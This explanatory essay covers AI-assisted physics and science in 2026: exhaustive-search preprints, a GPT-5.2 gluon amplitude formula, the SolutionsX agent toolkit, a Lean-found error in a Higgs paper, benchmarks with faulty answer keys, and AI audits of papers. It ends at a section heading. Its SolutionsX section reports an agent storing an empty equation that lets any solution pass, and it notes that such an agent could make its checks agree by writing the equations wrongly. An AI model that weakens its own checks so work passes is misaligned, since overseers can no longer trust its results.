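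For lattices, which are regular arrays of points, the corresponding identity is Siegel's mass formula. It gives the sum of 1/(number of symmetries) over all lattices of a given type before they have been listed. For one type in eight dimensions, the sum is 1/696,729,600. A lattice called E₈ has exactly 696,729,600 symmetries, so it accounts for the whole sum and is the only lattice of its type. Schwartz applies the formula to string theory, where the allowed settings of certain fields form a lattice and each point is a candidate vacuum for a universe. Physicists usually explore these candidates one at a time, but they need the full list to find out whether any of them fixes the size and shape of all the hidden dimensions.

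A bug can make a program skip cases without warning. This is especially dangerous when the program reports that it found nothing, because there is then no list of results to add up as a check. Schwartz again guards against this with planted controls, here artificial cases of the same kind and size as the target. One control is seldom enough. If a bug makes the program skip a tenth of the search space, a single randomly placed control has a 90 per cent chance of missing the bug, while thirty such controls have about a 4 per cent chance of all missing it. Even thirty will miss a bug that affects only a rare type of case if none of the controls is of that type.

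Complete enumeration is also useful in medicine. Designers of clinical trials usually run a few thousand simulated trials to estimate how often a worthless drug would pass. Suppose ten patients take a drug, which passes if at least eight of them recover, and half of all patients recover without it. If the drug is worthless, it passes in 56 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, or 5.5 per cent of the time. An estimate from 2,000 simulated trials could easily be between 4.5 and 6.5 per cent. Counting every outcome removes that noise, but the result is still wrong if the recovery rate without the drug is not one half.

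### Claims about the world

Exact arithmetic helps less when the main uncertainty lies in the data or the interpretation. The preprint on ozone shows both its value and its limits. US law limits ozone in outdoor air to 70 parts per billion, and a monitoring site passes or fails on a three-year average truncated to a whole number. A site with yearly values of 70, 71 and 71 passes because its average of 70.67 is truncated to 70. With rounding, the figure would be 71 and the site would fail. Schwartz repeats the whole chain of calculations from the public monitoring data to determine how much truncation matters.

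The result also depends on which readings are included. *Mean estimation in spatial functional data* (2026), a statistical study of California's ozone readings for 2023, excluded readings flagged as exceptional events, dropped days with less than 75 per cent of their data, and kept only the highest of any duplicates. Regulators have to make similar decisions, and leaving out a few smoky days can affect the result more than the last digit does. Exact arithmetic also can't determine whether truncation is a loophole or a fair allowance for measurement error.

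The difficulty with the Medicare preprint is deciding what a rule requires. Medicare turns quality scores into star ratings by dividing them into groups of scores that are as similar as possible. The usual programs can stop before they reach the best division, but a method published in 1958 always finds it. A published boundary that differs from the best division is an error if the rule requires that division, but not if the rule prescribes the program that produced the boundary, because that program's output is then correct by definition. Schwartz's audits have a category for numbers that can be determined only under unstated conventions, which would suit an ambiguous rule.

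In the preprint on oxygen, Schwartz and the Harvard geochemist David Johnston use a minimal model of the early Earth's ocean and atmosphere. Oxygen built up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. According to *What the Solar System Can Teach Us About Rocky Exoplanets* (2026), this was probably because cyanobacteria produced it and sediments buried organic matter efficiently. Ball arithmetic can prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium, where gains and losses of oxygen balance, within a given range of values, but only evidence from ancient rocks can show whether the model's equations describe the Earth. The history may be complicated. *Simulations of the Evolving Ozone Layer* (2026) cites a 2021 *Nature* paper, co-written by Johnston, about a 200-million-year delay before the atmosphere became permanently oxygenated.

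The Voynich manuscript is the hardest case because there is little to check an answer against. *A Generative Grammar Underlying the Voynich Manuscript, the Pastiche Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the manuscript's alphabet, content and author are all unknown. Schwartz's preprint is titled *How the Voynich Manuscript was written*, but others have announced answers before. Timm (2014), in *How the Voynich Manuscript was created*, studied words with similar spellings and claimed to have revealed the method that generated the text. A year earlier, the physicist Marcelo Montemurro and a colleague concluded that the text's statistics were too similar to those of real languages for it to be fake, Chen reports for the American Physical Society.

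Schwartz turns each proposed reading into a probability model, fits it to some of the pages and tests it on the rest. A failure counts against a reading only if the same test has detected disguised real text. This method can rule out bad readings, but the best of those tested may still be wrong, because the true one may not be among them.

Multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat a study under every reasonable combination of choices, is a more suitable test for claims like these. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, points out that coding agents have made this very easy. The choices can vary widely, as when thirty agents asked to replicate one study of bacterial RNA produced eighteen incompatible procedures, which Torres (2026) reports in *No. 033*. If a conclusion holds under only a few of the possible procedures, computing the result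 of each procedure exactly doesn't make the conclusion more reliable.

### Correct but unremarkable

Schwartz's approach made uninteresting results more likely. According to the summary of his essay, he "stopped fighting Claude" and let it find problems suited to its abilities. A problem may suit Claude because a method from one field fits an equation in another, even if nobody in the second field needs the answer. This would explain why many of the early connections were correct but unremarkable.

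The field experts whom Schwartz brought in changed which questions the project pursued. Biologists can use the exact results in the population genetics preprint, written with Michael Desai, to find where their software stops being reliable. They infer how helpful or harmful mutations are with programs such as polyDFE, dadi and fastDFE, and rounding errors can affect these programs when natural selection is strong and samples are large.

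In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) describes a much larger experiment that showed the same gap between rigour and importance. Over twelve weeks, 936 AI agents produced 936 studies. Raters who didn't know which papers came from agents scored the agents' studies higher than recent human preprints for rigour, but lower for novelty and significance.

A specialist co-author can recognise an unrealistic prior or a question that nobody is asking, but can't judge the finished paper independently. As of early December 2026, no outside specialist seems to have published an assessment of the BootLoops preprints in biology, public health or history.

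## Results released with a repeatable check: gluon amplitudes and supergravity solutions

Readers of the BootLoops preprints on biology or history have to wait for a specialist's opinion, but two other AI-assisted projects of 2026 gave readers tests they can repeat themselves, regardless of who or what produced the result. One project released a formula for gluon amplitudes with a recursion that generates the correct values. The other released a program that substitutes a supergravity solution into the equations it is supposed to satisfy.

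### An amplitude that textbooks set to zero

An amplitude is a number that physicists calculate for each way particles can collide or decay, and the square of its size gives the probability of that outcome. At tree level, they keep only the Feynman diagrams without closed loops, but the number of these diagrams still grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles.

Every gluon has one of two spin orientations, called plus and minus helicity. According to a standard argument, the tree-level amplitude is zero if one gluon is minus and all the others are plus. Each of the n gluons contributes a polarization vector, and vectors combine into a number only in pairs. With a suitable choice of reference vector, any two polarization vectors combine to zero, so each must pair with a momentum instead. The diagrams supply at most n − 2 momenta, which is too few.

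In February 2026, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues showed in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that this argument has a gap. The momentum of a massless particle splits into two halves, each a pair of numbers. The convenient choice requires dividing by a quantity that is zero when the first halves of the momenta all line up. In this "half-collinear" regime, the argument fails and the amplitude is nonzero.

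No collider can reproduce this regime. In ordinary space-time each half determines the other, so if the first halves line up, the second halves do too. The two halves are independent only in Klein space, a mathematical space-time with two time dimensions, or if the momenta are complex numbers. Theorists study such cases to learn about the structure of the theory.

### Who did what

Four of the authors are academic physicists, one of whom also works at OpenAI. The fifth, Kevin Weil, signed on behalf of OpenAI. The preprint and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) give the same basic account of the work.

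| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and the regime | The physicists |
| Calculating the amplitude for up to six gluons | The physicists, by hand |
| Simplifying these results | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Guessing a formula for any number of gluons | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Finding the same formula and proving it | An internal OpenAI model, in about 12 hours |
| Checking the solution | The physicists |

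The last step took about a week, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). OpenAI calls the internal model's argument a formal proof, but the preprint presents it as ordinary mathematics, which a reader has to follow line by line.

The simplification applies when one gluon decays into all the others. The hand calculation has 2 terms for four gluons, 8 for five and 32 for six. To write the short version, let (a, b) be the second half of a gluon's momentum, and let s(i,j) be the sign, +1 or −1, of bᵢaⱼ − aᵢbⱼ. The decaying gluon, number 1, has a negative a, the others have a positive a, and all the pairs add up to zero. Apart from standard factors, the amplitude is then

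A = ½[s(1,2) + s(2,3)] × ½[s(1,2+3) + s(3,4)] × … × ½[s(1,2+…+(n−1)) + s(n−1,n)]

where 2+3 means that the pairs of gluons 2 and 3 are added together. Each factor is 1, −1 or 0, so the whole amplitude is too.

### Testing the formula

A reader can test the formula on four gluons with the pairs (−3, −4), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3). The hand calculation for four gluons gave ½[s(2,3)s(4,1) + s(1,2)s(3,4)]. Physicists calculate a separate amplitude for each order of the gluons around a circle, and three of these orders are enough for a test.

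| Order | Hand calculation | Short formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |

The three values also add up to zero, as they must. If gluon 1 were a photon, it could not interact with gluons at tree level, so the contributions from its three possible positions would have to cancel.

This agreement is no evidence that the formula holds for more than six gluons, because GPT-5.2 Pro based its guess on the cases up to six. A pattern that fits the first few cases can fail at the next one. For example, joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines cuts the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but six points give at most 31 rather than 32. For the gluon formula, the cases that were not used to make the guess start at seven gluons.

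The preprint gives a recursion for the amplitude with any number n of gluons, derived from the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method equivalent to adding up the Feynman diagrams. A reader can program the preprint's recursion and compare the results with the formula for seven or eight gluons. The proof that the formula holds for every n is also based on this recursion.

The recursion divides the outgoing gluons, in order, into groups. The main step of the proof shows that any group of two or more contributes nothing in a decay. Each gluon has a slope, b/a. For a group to contribute, the slopes would have to step down wherever the later ones have a higher average than the earlier ones, and step up wherever they have a lower average, which is impossible for any list of numbers. This leaves only the division into single gluons, and a few lines of algebra turn its contribution into the formula.

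The paper also uses the soft theorem, which requires that as one gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude for n gluons becomes the amplitude for n − 1 gluons times a known factor. This is a weak test for the last gluon in the list, because the last factor of the formula is exactly the factor the theorem requires. The test is more demanding for a gluon in the middle, where two factors of the formula have to combine correctly. Unlike the comparison with the recursion, the soft theorem could reveal a mistake in the recursion itself. The paper reports that the recursion passes this test and several others outside the decay region, but leaves the details for a later paper.

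The internal model is not public, but that doesn't matter for correctness, because the proof and the recursion are both in the preprint.

### How new and how important

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, calls the result new in its roundup *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) but attributes the main insight to people. The preprint credits Edward Witten with an earlier observation that pointed to such amplitudes, and Anthropic also names Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich. In Anthropic's view, GPT-5.2 contributed pattern recognition rather than the knowledge of where to look, and the paper would have been interesting even without the short formula.

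Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, who first came across these processes about fifteen years ago, was pleased by how simple the expressions are. In a comment that OpenAI published, he wrote that he had long suspected that computers could automate the search for simple formulas, and that this example seemed especially well suited to AI. Andrew Strominger, a coauthor, told the Harvard Gazette that the specific findings would interest "the cognoscenti" of a subfield.

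The preprint's title could also mislead, because these amplitudes are still zero for almost all momenta, as the textbooks state. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (August 2026) derives this again and describes the new results as nonzero "distributional" expressions (infinitely narrow spikes) confined to the half-collinear regime.

*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) followed in March and found the same effect for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. According to OpenAI's *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons*, the team gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to construct the gravitational version. The work shows that the method carries over to gravity, but it isn't an independent check of the gluon result because the model started from that result.

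### Supergravity solutions as code

Supergravity combines Einstein's theory of gravity with supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between matter particles and force carriers. A solution is a set of formulas for the shape of space-time and the fields in it, for example around a black hole. Finding a solution can take months, but it can be tested routinely by substituting the formulas into the theory's equations and checking whether all the terms cancel.

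Newton's gravity gives a simple example. In empty space, the gravitational potential φ around a star must satisfy

(1/r²) d/dr (r² dφ/dr) = 0

where r is the distance from the star. For φ = 1/r, the expression in brackets is −1, whose derivative is zero, so the equation holds. If a misprint turns 1/r into 1/r², the left-hand side becomes 2/r⁴, and the mistake is obvious.

In supergravity, the same test is too long to do by hand. *SolutionsX* (Dimitrov, 2026) presents a package for the algebra program Mathematica that stores theories and solutions as code, together with the calculations that test them. One example is a five-dimensional black hole. Substituting it into Einstein's equations gives a five-by-five table with 16 different entries that are not obviously zero, and Mathematica reduces every one to zero. The package then tests the solution against the electromagnetic field equation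 and the condition for supersymmetry.

Stored solutions can also be checked against each other. The database contains a more general black hole that should reduce to the first one for certain parameter values. After a change of coordinates, the difference between the two space-times simplifies to zero at those values. Anyone with Mathematica, a commercial program, can repeat these tests.

### An agent that has to show its evidence

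SolutionsX also has a toolkit that lets an AI agent, Claude Code, add new entries. The agent decides what to try and Mathematica does the algebra. Dimitrov sums up the rules as "cheap attempts, loud failures, auditable claims". Claude Code developed the toolkit after discussing its design extensively with Dimitrov.

When an attempt reaches its time limit, the toolkit stops the calculation but keeps all earlier results. Leftover definitions in a long session can affect later results without anyone noticing, so a program called reporter reruns the agent's script in a fresh session. It returns the full transcript and lists every line that looks like an error or a warning, but the agent has to judge the transcript, which the user can also read. The agent then delivers a notebook that contains only inputs, so users generate the outputs on their own computers. After too many failed attempts at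 one obstacle, the agent must stop and write a report that includes the one question whose answer would help most.

Dimitrov gave the agent three tasks. None of the runs had access to earlier attempts.

| Task | Time | Setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Build a theory of gravity in three dimensions and show that a known black hole solves it | About 35 minutes | 4 |
| Reproduce an accelerating black hole from a published paper | 40 minutes | 5 |
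| Reproduce that paper's results on the black hole's energy, charges and entropy | 2 hours 1 minute | 6 |

The agent completed all three. The productive algebra took 12 minutes, and the agent spent most of the remaining time reading examples, choosing an approach and writing notebooks. The human input was three prompts and two interventions. One intervention was a suggestion to replace an angle with its cosine, after which a test that had timed out three times ran in a tenth of a second.

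Seven failures produced a wrong or empty answer with no error message. The toolkit's written list of known traps helped the agent catch six of them. The other occurred in the first task, when the agent copied a formula from an old notebook in which a line break split a long product in two. Mathematica read only the first half, which was a constant, and returned zero as the equation of motion, which the agent stored. Every space-time satisfies 0 = 0, so any solution would have passed the test. The mistake surfaced minutes later, when a different calculation failed.

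Testing a deliberately wrong solution would have exposed the empty equation at once. An agent that writes both the equations and the solution can make the two agree by getting the equations wrong. This kind of mistake was less likely in the second task, where the agent took its theory unchanged from Dimitrov's collection.

The evidence that the toolkit helps is much weaker than the evidence for the solutions. An earlier attempt without it ran for about twelve hours and failed, but Dimitrov made no controlled comparison. Claude Code also wrote almost all of the section that describes the runs. Readers can rerun the check on the solutions themselves, but they would have to ask Dimitrov for the logs to verify how the agent found them.

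### What a formal proof would add

SolutionsX relies on Mathematica to simplify expressions correctly, and some of its rules hold only under certain conditions. One rule replaces √(ab) with √a × √b. If a and b are both −1, the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. Dimitrov avoids the problem by keeping the factors under the square roots positive, but Mathematica applies the rule whether or not they are positive. In Lean, the author would have to prove that the rule's conditions hold before using it. Lean also checks every finished proof with a small core program, so a mistake in the much larger programs that help write proofs can't make a false theorem pass.

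Few results in physics have this kind of proof. The largest collection in Lean is Physlib, an open-source library formerly called PhysLean that has since merged with a library on quantum information. Its contributors derive consequences from the assumptions physicists normally make, without waiting for agreed axioms. Someone can later derive those assumptions from deeper ones. The method already works on an enormous scale in mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis one day after the proof's release.

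### An error in a standard reference

Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath wanted to add some textbook results to Physlib. He chose a widely cited 2006 paper, *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, because it was mathematical and he expected it to be right. The paper studies a theory with a second set of Higgs fields. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports that the attempt revealed that the 2006 paper's main theorem on stability was false.

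A potential gives the energy of the fields, and it is stable if this energy has a lowest possible limit. Without one, the fields could keep falling to lower energies forever. The potential can be written as

V = K × J₂(k) + K² × J₄(k)

where K is the overall strength of the fields and k is a vector, of length at most 1, that describes how they are arranged. The 2006 paper held that V is stable if every k has either a positive J₄, or a J₄ of zero and a J₂ that is not negative. This does guarantee a lowest energy for each k. But there are infinitely many values of k, and their lowest energies may have no common limit.

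Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It satisfies the condition, because J₄ is zero only at k₁ = 1, where k₂ must also be zero. With k₁ = cos α and k₂ = −sin α, the lowest energy for a given α is −¼ cot²(α/2).

| α | Lowest energy |
|---|---|
| 90° | −0.25 |
| 10° | −32.7 |
| 1° | −3,283 |
| 0.1° | About −328,000 |
| Exactly 0° | 0 |

The energy has no lower limit as α approaches zero, but this problem does not appear at α = 0. A numerical search that varies α in steps of 10 degrees would find a lowest energy of about −33, which would make the potential look stable.

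Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that this potential is unstable and satisfies the 2006 condition. Maniatis and colleagues have since added the missing condition to the arXiv version of their paper and thanked him. The error probably does little practical damage, because it affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists consider only the K² term, for which the paper's conclusions hold.

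Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper through formalisation. Because the paper was one of the first research papers in physics that anyone tried to formalise, he worries that many others contain similar errors. A single case can't show how common such errors are, but this one had remained in a standard reference for twenty years.

### What the computer does not certify

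Suppose someone defines force in Lean as mass times velocity. Lean will then accept a proof that a body with no force on it must be at rest, because if mv = 0 and m is not zero, v has to be zero. The proof is valid, but the theorem is wrong about nature, where force is mass times acceleration and a body with no force on it can keep moving. Lean cannot check which definition is physically correct.

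A much deeper theorem has the same limitation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, with a version in Lean, that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The theorem is about the equations, which treat a fluid as perfectly continuous. Water consists of molecules, so the equations no longer describe it near a singularity. Kovac (2026), in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, writes that practical applications may be years away, if they ever arrive.

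The exact wording of a theorem matters even within mathematics. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the Navier-Stokes proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes its stated theorem, but people have to decide whether that is the theorem they wanted.

Tooby-Smith's paper makes this decision easier by labelling its starting points. Of its thirty numbered items, five are inputs, such as the formula for the potential and the definition of stability. A physicist who accepts these doesn't need to recheck the proofs that follow. Tooby-Smith did not use AI extensively, and he argues that this gives extra assurance that the Lean statements mean what he intended, because people wrote and checked all of them. If a model had written the statements, someone would still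 have to compare each input with the physics.

Even correct inputs describe only a model of nature. Maniatis and colleagues note that their analysis is classical and that a more detailed study should include quantum corrections. The corrected theorem also doesn't establish whether a second set of Higgs fields exists.

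## Physics tests in which the human answer key was wrong

Tooby-Smith found a false theorem in a paper that physicists had relied on for twenty years. Experts also make errors in the tests that researchers use to measure how well models do physics. These tests compare a model's answer with a reference answer. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 found that when the two answers differed, the test was often at fault.

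### Fifty unpublished problems

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that the models of early 2025 failed to solve most research-level problems. About a year later, Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru gave a model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got the answer wrong but did better than he expected, so he and a colleague set out to build a larger test.

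*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 physics problems on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert would typically need about a day or less for each. The physicists who contributed the problems either used unpublished results from their notes or, more often, changed a calculation from a recent paper so that the old answer no longer applied. A model therefore couldn't just look up the answers. But some contributors had used AI to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked.

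One problem asks for the Page time of a black hole, a turning point in how information escapes from it. A published paper does the calculation in five space-time dimensions, but the problem is set in four. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care at the endpoints, where the equations become singular. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

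Each agent received one prompt per problem, with no hints, and usually had up to eight hours. The test uses numerical answers wherever possible to avoid disputes over whether formulas are equivalent.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

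Astra's run with web search cost $116.28, or about $2.37 per correct answer. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

### How the answer key changed

According to Kagan-Kans, Raju presented preliminary results in September 2026 in which the leading models solved about 60 per cent of the problems. When the full set was ready, Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of it. Raju's group then showed Astra the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked it to find its mistakes. In all but one case, it instead pointed to errors in the human solutions.

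The contributors re-examined their work and corrected subtle errors they found. Each corrected answer matched Astra's, raising its score from nearly 90 per cent to 98 per cent (49 problems), a gain of about five problems. Andreas Karch admitted that one of the faulty solutions was his, and he now has Astra recheck his old papers.

Chandra and colleagues don't identify the disputed problems or describe the corrections, so a reader can't judge any single case. If the contributors knew what Astra had objected to, their checks also weren't blind. But an error is much easier to confirm once someone has pointed to the faulty step, and few of these answers are numbers that anyone could guess.

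The published grades for each problem also support the corrected answers. Opus, which comes from a different company, matched the final key on 48 of the 50 problems in at least one of its two runs. It missed only the problem that no model solved and one about a series for π, so it also reached the corrected answer in every disputed case, except possibly the π series. The two models may still share some mistakes, but unlike the verifiers in Hsu's project, each worked from the question alone.

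The corrections were to problems that Astra seemed to have got wrong. If Astra and a contributor had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it.

The problem that no model solved shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. The reference solution uses a term that depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier, and fractional derivatives, which extend the ordinary derivative to orders such as 1/3. Chandra and colleagues concede that this stretches the meaning of "differential equation" and might seem unfair, but they would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well.

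### A wrong key worked through

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Yale University, shows several disputed answers in full. One comes from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of questions written by experts. An observer sees four stars, with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at 90 degrees to each other and star 3 at 135 degrees to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ is the angle between stars 3 and 4.

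Motion changes both the apparent direction of a star and the energy of its light. But for any two light rays with energies E₁ and E₂, relativity requires all observers to agree on the value of E₁E₂(1 − cos θ₁₂). Now consider the ratio

(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)]

Each star appears once above the line and once below it, so the energies cancel and all observers agree on the ratio. For the first observer all the angles are equal, so it is 1. It must also be 1 for the second observer, which gives

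(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) = (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 1/(1 + 1/√2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586

GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, gave this answer. The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The reviewer found that the reference solution had the right algebraic expression but made an error in the final arithmetic. Showing that the model was right requires the derivation, because the sign only rules out the reference answer.

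### What the regrading found

Ansari and colleagues had Yale physicists, from doctoral students to professors, review questions from six widely used tests. For four of the tests, the physicists reviewed the 250 questions for which GPT-5.6-Sol's answers in a separate trial run had all been marked wrong under the original grading. For the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed every question they selected, whether or not the model had seemed to fail it.

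| Test | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer rejected by the grader | Model's error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Last Exam*, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
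| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The first four rows add up to 143 faulty questions or keys, 95 grading errors and 12 errors by the model. Many of the grading errors were trivial. In one PHYBench problem, for example, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is a weight. The key gave the same quantity as √6P/18, but the grading program awarded no points. One faulty question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave neither a distance nor a speed.

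Not all of the 238 answers outside the 12 were right. Of these, 95 were correct and had been rejected by mistake. In the other 143 cases, the reviewers classified the problem as faulty, whether or not the model's answer was correct. Some of those answers were correct, as in the star problem, but other questions had no single right answer.

Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases, and they chose different causes for 56 of them. In 22 of these, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. A third review settled each dispute. Even if that review had blamed the model in all 22, at most 34 of the 250 cases would count as model errors. The reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced them.

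The changes in score should be read more cautiously, because the questions changed too. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, which left 116 of 202. If the model had scored nothing on those 86, removing them would by itself raise its score from 47 to about 82 per cent, more than the rise they measured. The higher score is therefore not separate evidence that the model was right. CMT-Benchmark is a fairer comparison, because the reviewers repaired 29 of its 30 faulty questions and used the same grading method before and after.

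The most striking result was on CritPt, where the score rose from about 32 to 94.4 per cent, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). The second figure counts a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, but the average over all attempts was 87.5 per cent. CritPt's official answers are not public, so the reviewers worked out their own, with one specialist per question.

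Ansari and colleagues reviewed 56 of the 70 questions. Before they changed any of them, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 per cent on those 56. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66 per cent on the full set, twice the official figure. The choice of questions therefore can't explain the gap. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of it to differences in evaluation.

Sous (2026) notes in *Is Physics Dead?* that GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6-Sol on the original CritPt. Astra scored 98 per cent on Raju's problems, which Chandra and colleagues think are more advanced on average. Without the regrading, a reader might have concluded from CritPt that the best models fail two out of three research calculations.

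### Who is wrong when expert and model disagree

Suppose that experts get one problem in ten wrong, about the rate in Raju's test, and that experts and models make mistakes independently. If the model gets 60 per cent right, the model alone is wrong on 36 per cent of the problems and the expert alone on 6 per cent, so it makes sense to assume that the model is wrong when they disagree. If the model gets 98 per cent right, it alone is wrong on about 2 per cent of the problems and the expert alone on about 10 per cent. Most disagreements then come from the expert's mistakes, but about one in six still involves a mistake by the model.

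These averages can't settle any particular dispute. That requires a third method that relies on neither answer. For the stars, checking a sign was enough to rule out the answer key. For a formula, a checker could evaluate the original integral numerically, as with the pendulum.

The answer key and the AI may also be answering different questions, which is worth checking first. A CritPt problem asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system but does not specify whether its coupling multiplies spin operators or Pauli matrices, which are twice as large. Energies computed with the two conventions differ by a factor of four, and both can be correct. Chandra and colleagues found similar gaps in a few of their own prompts and accepted answers in any convention the agents had used.

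Asking another model to compare an AI's answer with the key does not help if that model treats the key as correct. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers slightly altered correct reference solutions to make them wrong. All five grading models then marked correct answers as wrong because they did not match the altered solutions. It is better to give another model or a colleague only the question, then compare the answers.

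### What these tests leave out

Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers. They say Astra often gets the intermediate physics right too, but they did not measure this. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of theoretical physics, warns that numerical agreement alone does not show that an analytical argument is valid. The argument in a physics paper also has to be right, because readers may reuse its intermediate formulas.

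The remaining mistakes are also the kind that could easily go unnoticed in a paper. In one question from *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the symmetry factors of three Feynman diagrams, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. In another, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it treated the fragments' landing points as their positions at a single moment, which requires an extra assumption because the fragments can land at different times. The model made the same mistake in all four attempts at each question.

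The people who write a test have already made most of the decisions that a paper's author would have to defend. One contributor to Raju's test asked how fast axions, hypothetical low-mass particles, turn into photons inside a material. To get a single number, the test's writers had to specify how the material responds to electric fields, the strength of the interaction, and the axion's speed and mass. Another problem concerns random fluctuations in the energy that a distant observer measures. The prompt limits the angular detail the observer can detect, and it includes a note that this model is imprecise and an instruction to accept it. A referee would want to know whether that limit was reasonable, but the agent gets no credit for asking.

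Sous, a co-author of the regrading study, considers such choices the hardest part of physics. In 1983, when no computer could do the direct calculation, Robert Laughlin explained a puzzling effect in thin layers of electrons by guessing the form of their joint quantum state, which won him a Nobel Prize. Chandra and colleagues write that, in their experience, current agents are not good at replacing an overly hard problem with a simpler one that is still interesting.

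Results on open problems are much weaker. Ansari and colleagues tried agents on several in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra solved 14 per cent of them on average. No reference answers exist, so four models judged the solutions, and the figure depends on how well models recognise a correct solution.

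## AI searches for errors in published papers

Researchers now also use AI models to check papers published years ago. In November 2026, the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that his project had used Claude Opus 5.5 to identify 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. The computer scientist Greg Durrett replied that Claude was wrong about many of them. A month earlier, five researchers had reported a similar search of mathematics preprints. They found major errors about four times as often in older preprints as in the newest ones.

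A reviewer, human or AI, can miss a real error or raise a false alarm by reporting an error that isn't there. Suppose a set of papers contains 20 errors, and a reviewer reports 50 supposed errors, of which 15 are real. The reviewer has found 75 per cent of the errors (its recall), but only 30 per cent of its reports are right (its precision). Recall alone can mislead, because a reviewer that objected to every line would never miss an error. Neither recall nor precision can be calculated from the total number of reports alone, which is what Handmer's 872 is.

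### From 150,000 papers to 659

Handmer wrote that the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and "audited 50,000 for issues". *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined the project's website and found that most of those papers had received only a superficial check.

| Stage | Papers | What the project did |
|---|---|---|
| Index | About 150,000 | Added them to its collection |
| Screening | 50,269 | Searched for surface signs of trouble |
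| Detailed examination | 659 | Looked for errors in the science |

The surface signs included phrases typical of paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers), leftover chatbot text, passages shared with other papers, retractions, and forgotten notes such as "TODO". This screening found very little wrong. All 872 errors came from the last stage, which covered the 200 most-cited papers and 459 that the project added later.

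The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing 872 major errors by 50,269 papers gives one for every 58 papers, which seems plausible. Dividing by 659 gives 1.3 per paper, in a group that includes the papers astronomers have read and used most. Either the best-known work in the field has far more major errors than its readers have noticed, or many of the entries are minor or false.

### The first error on the list

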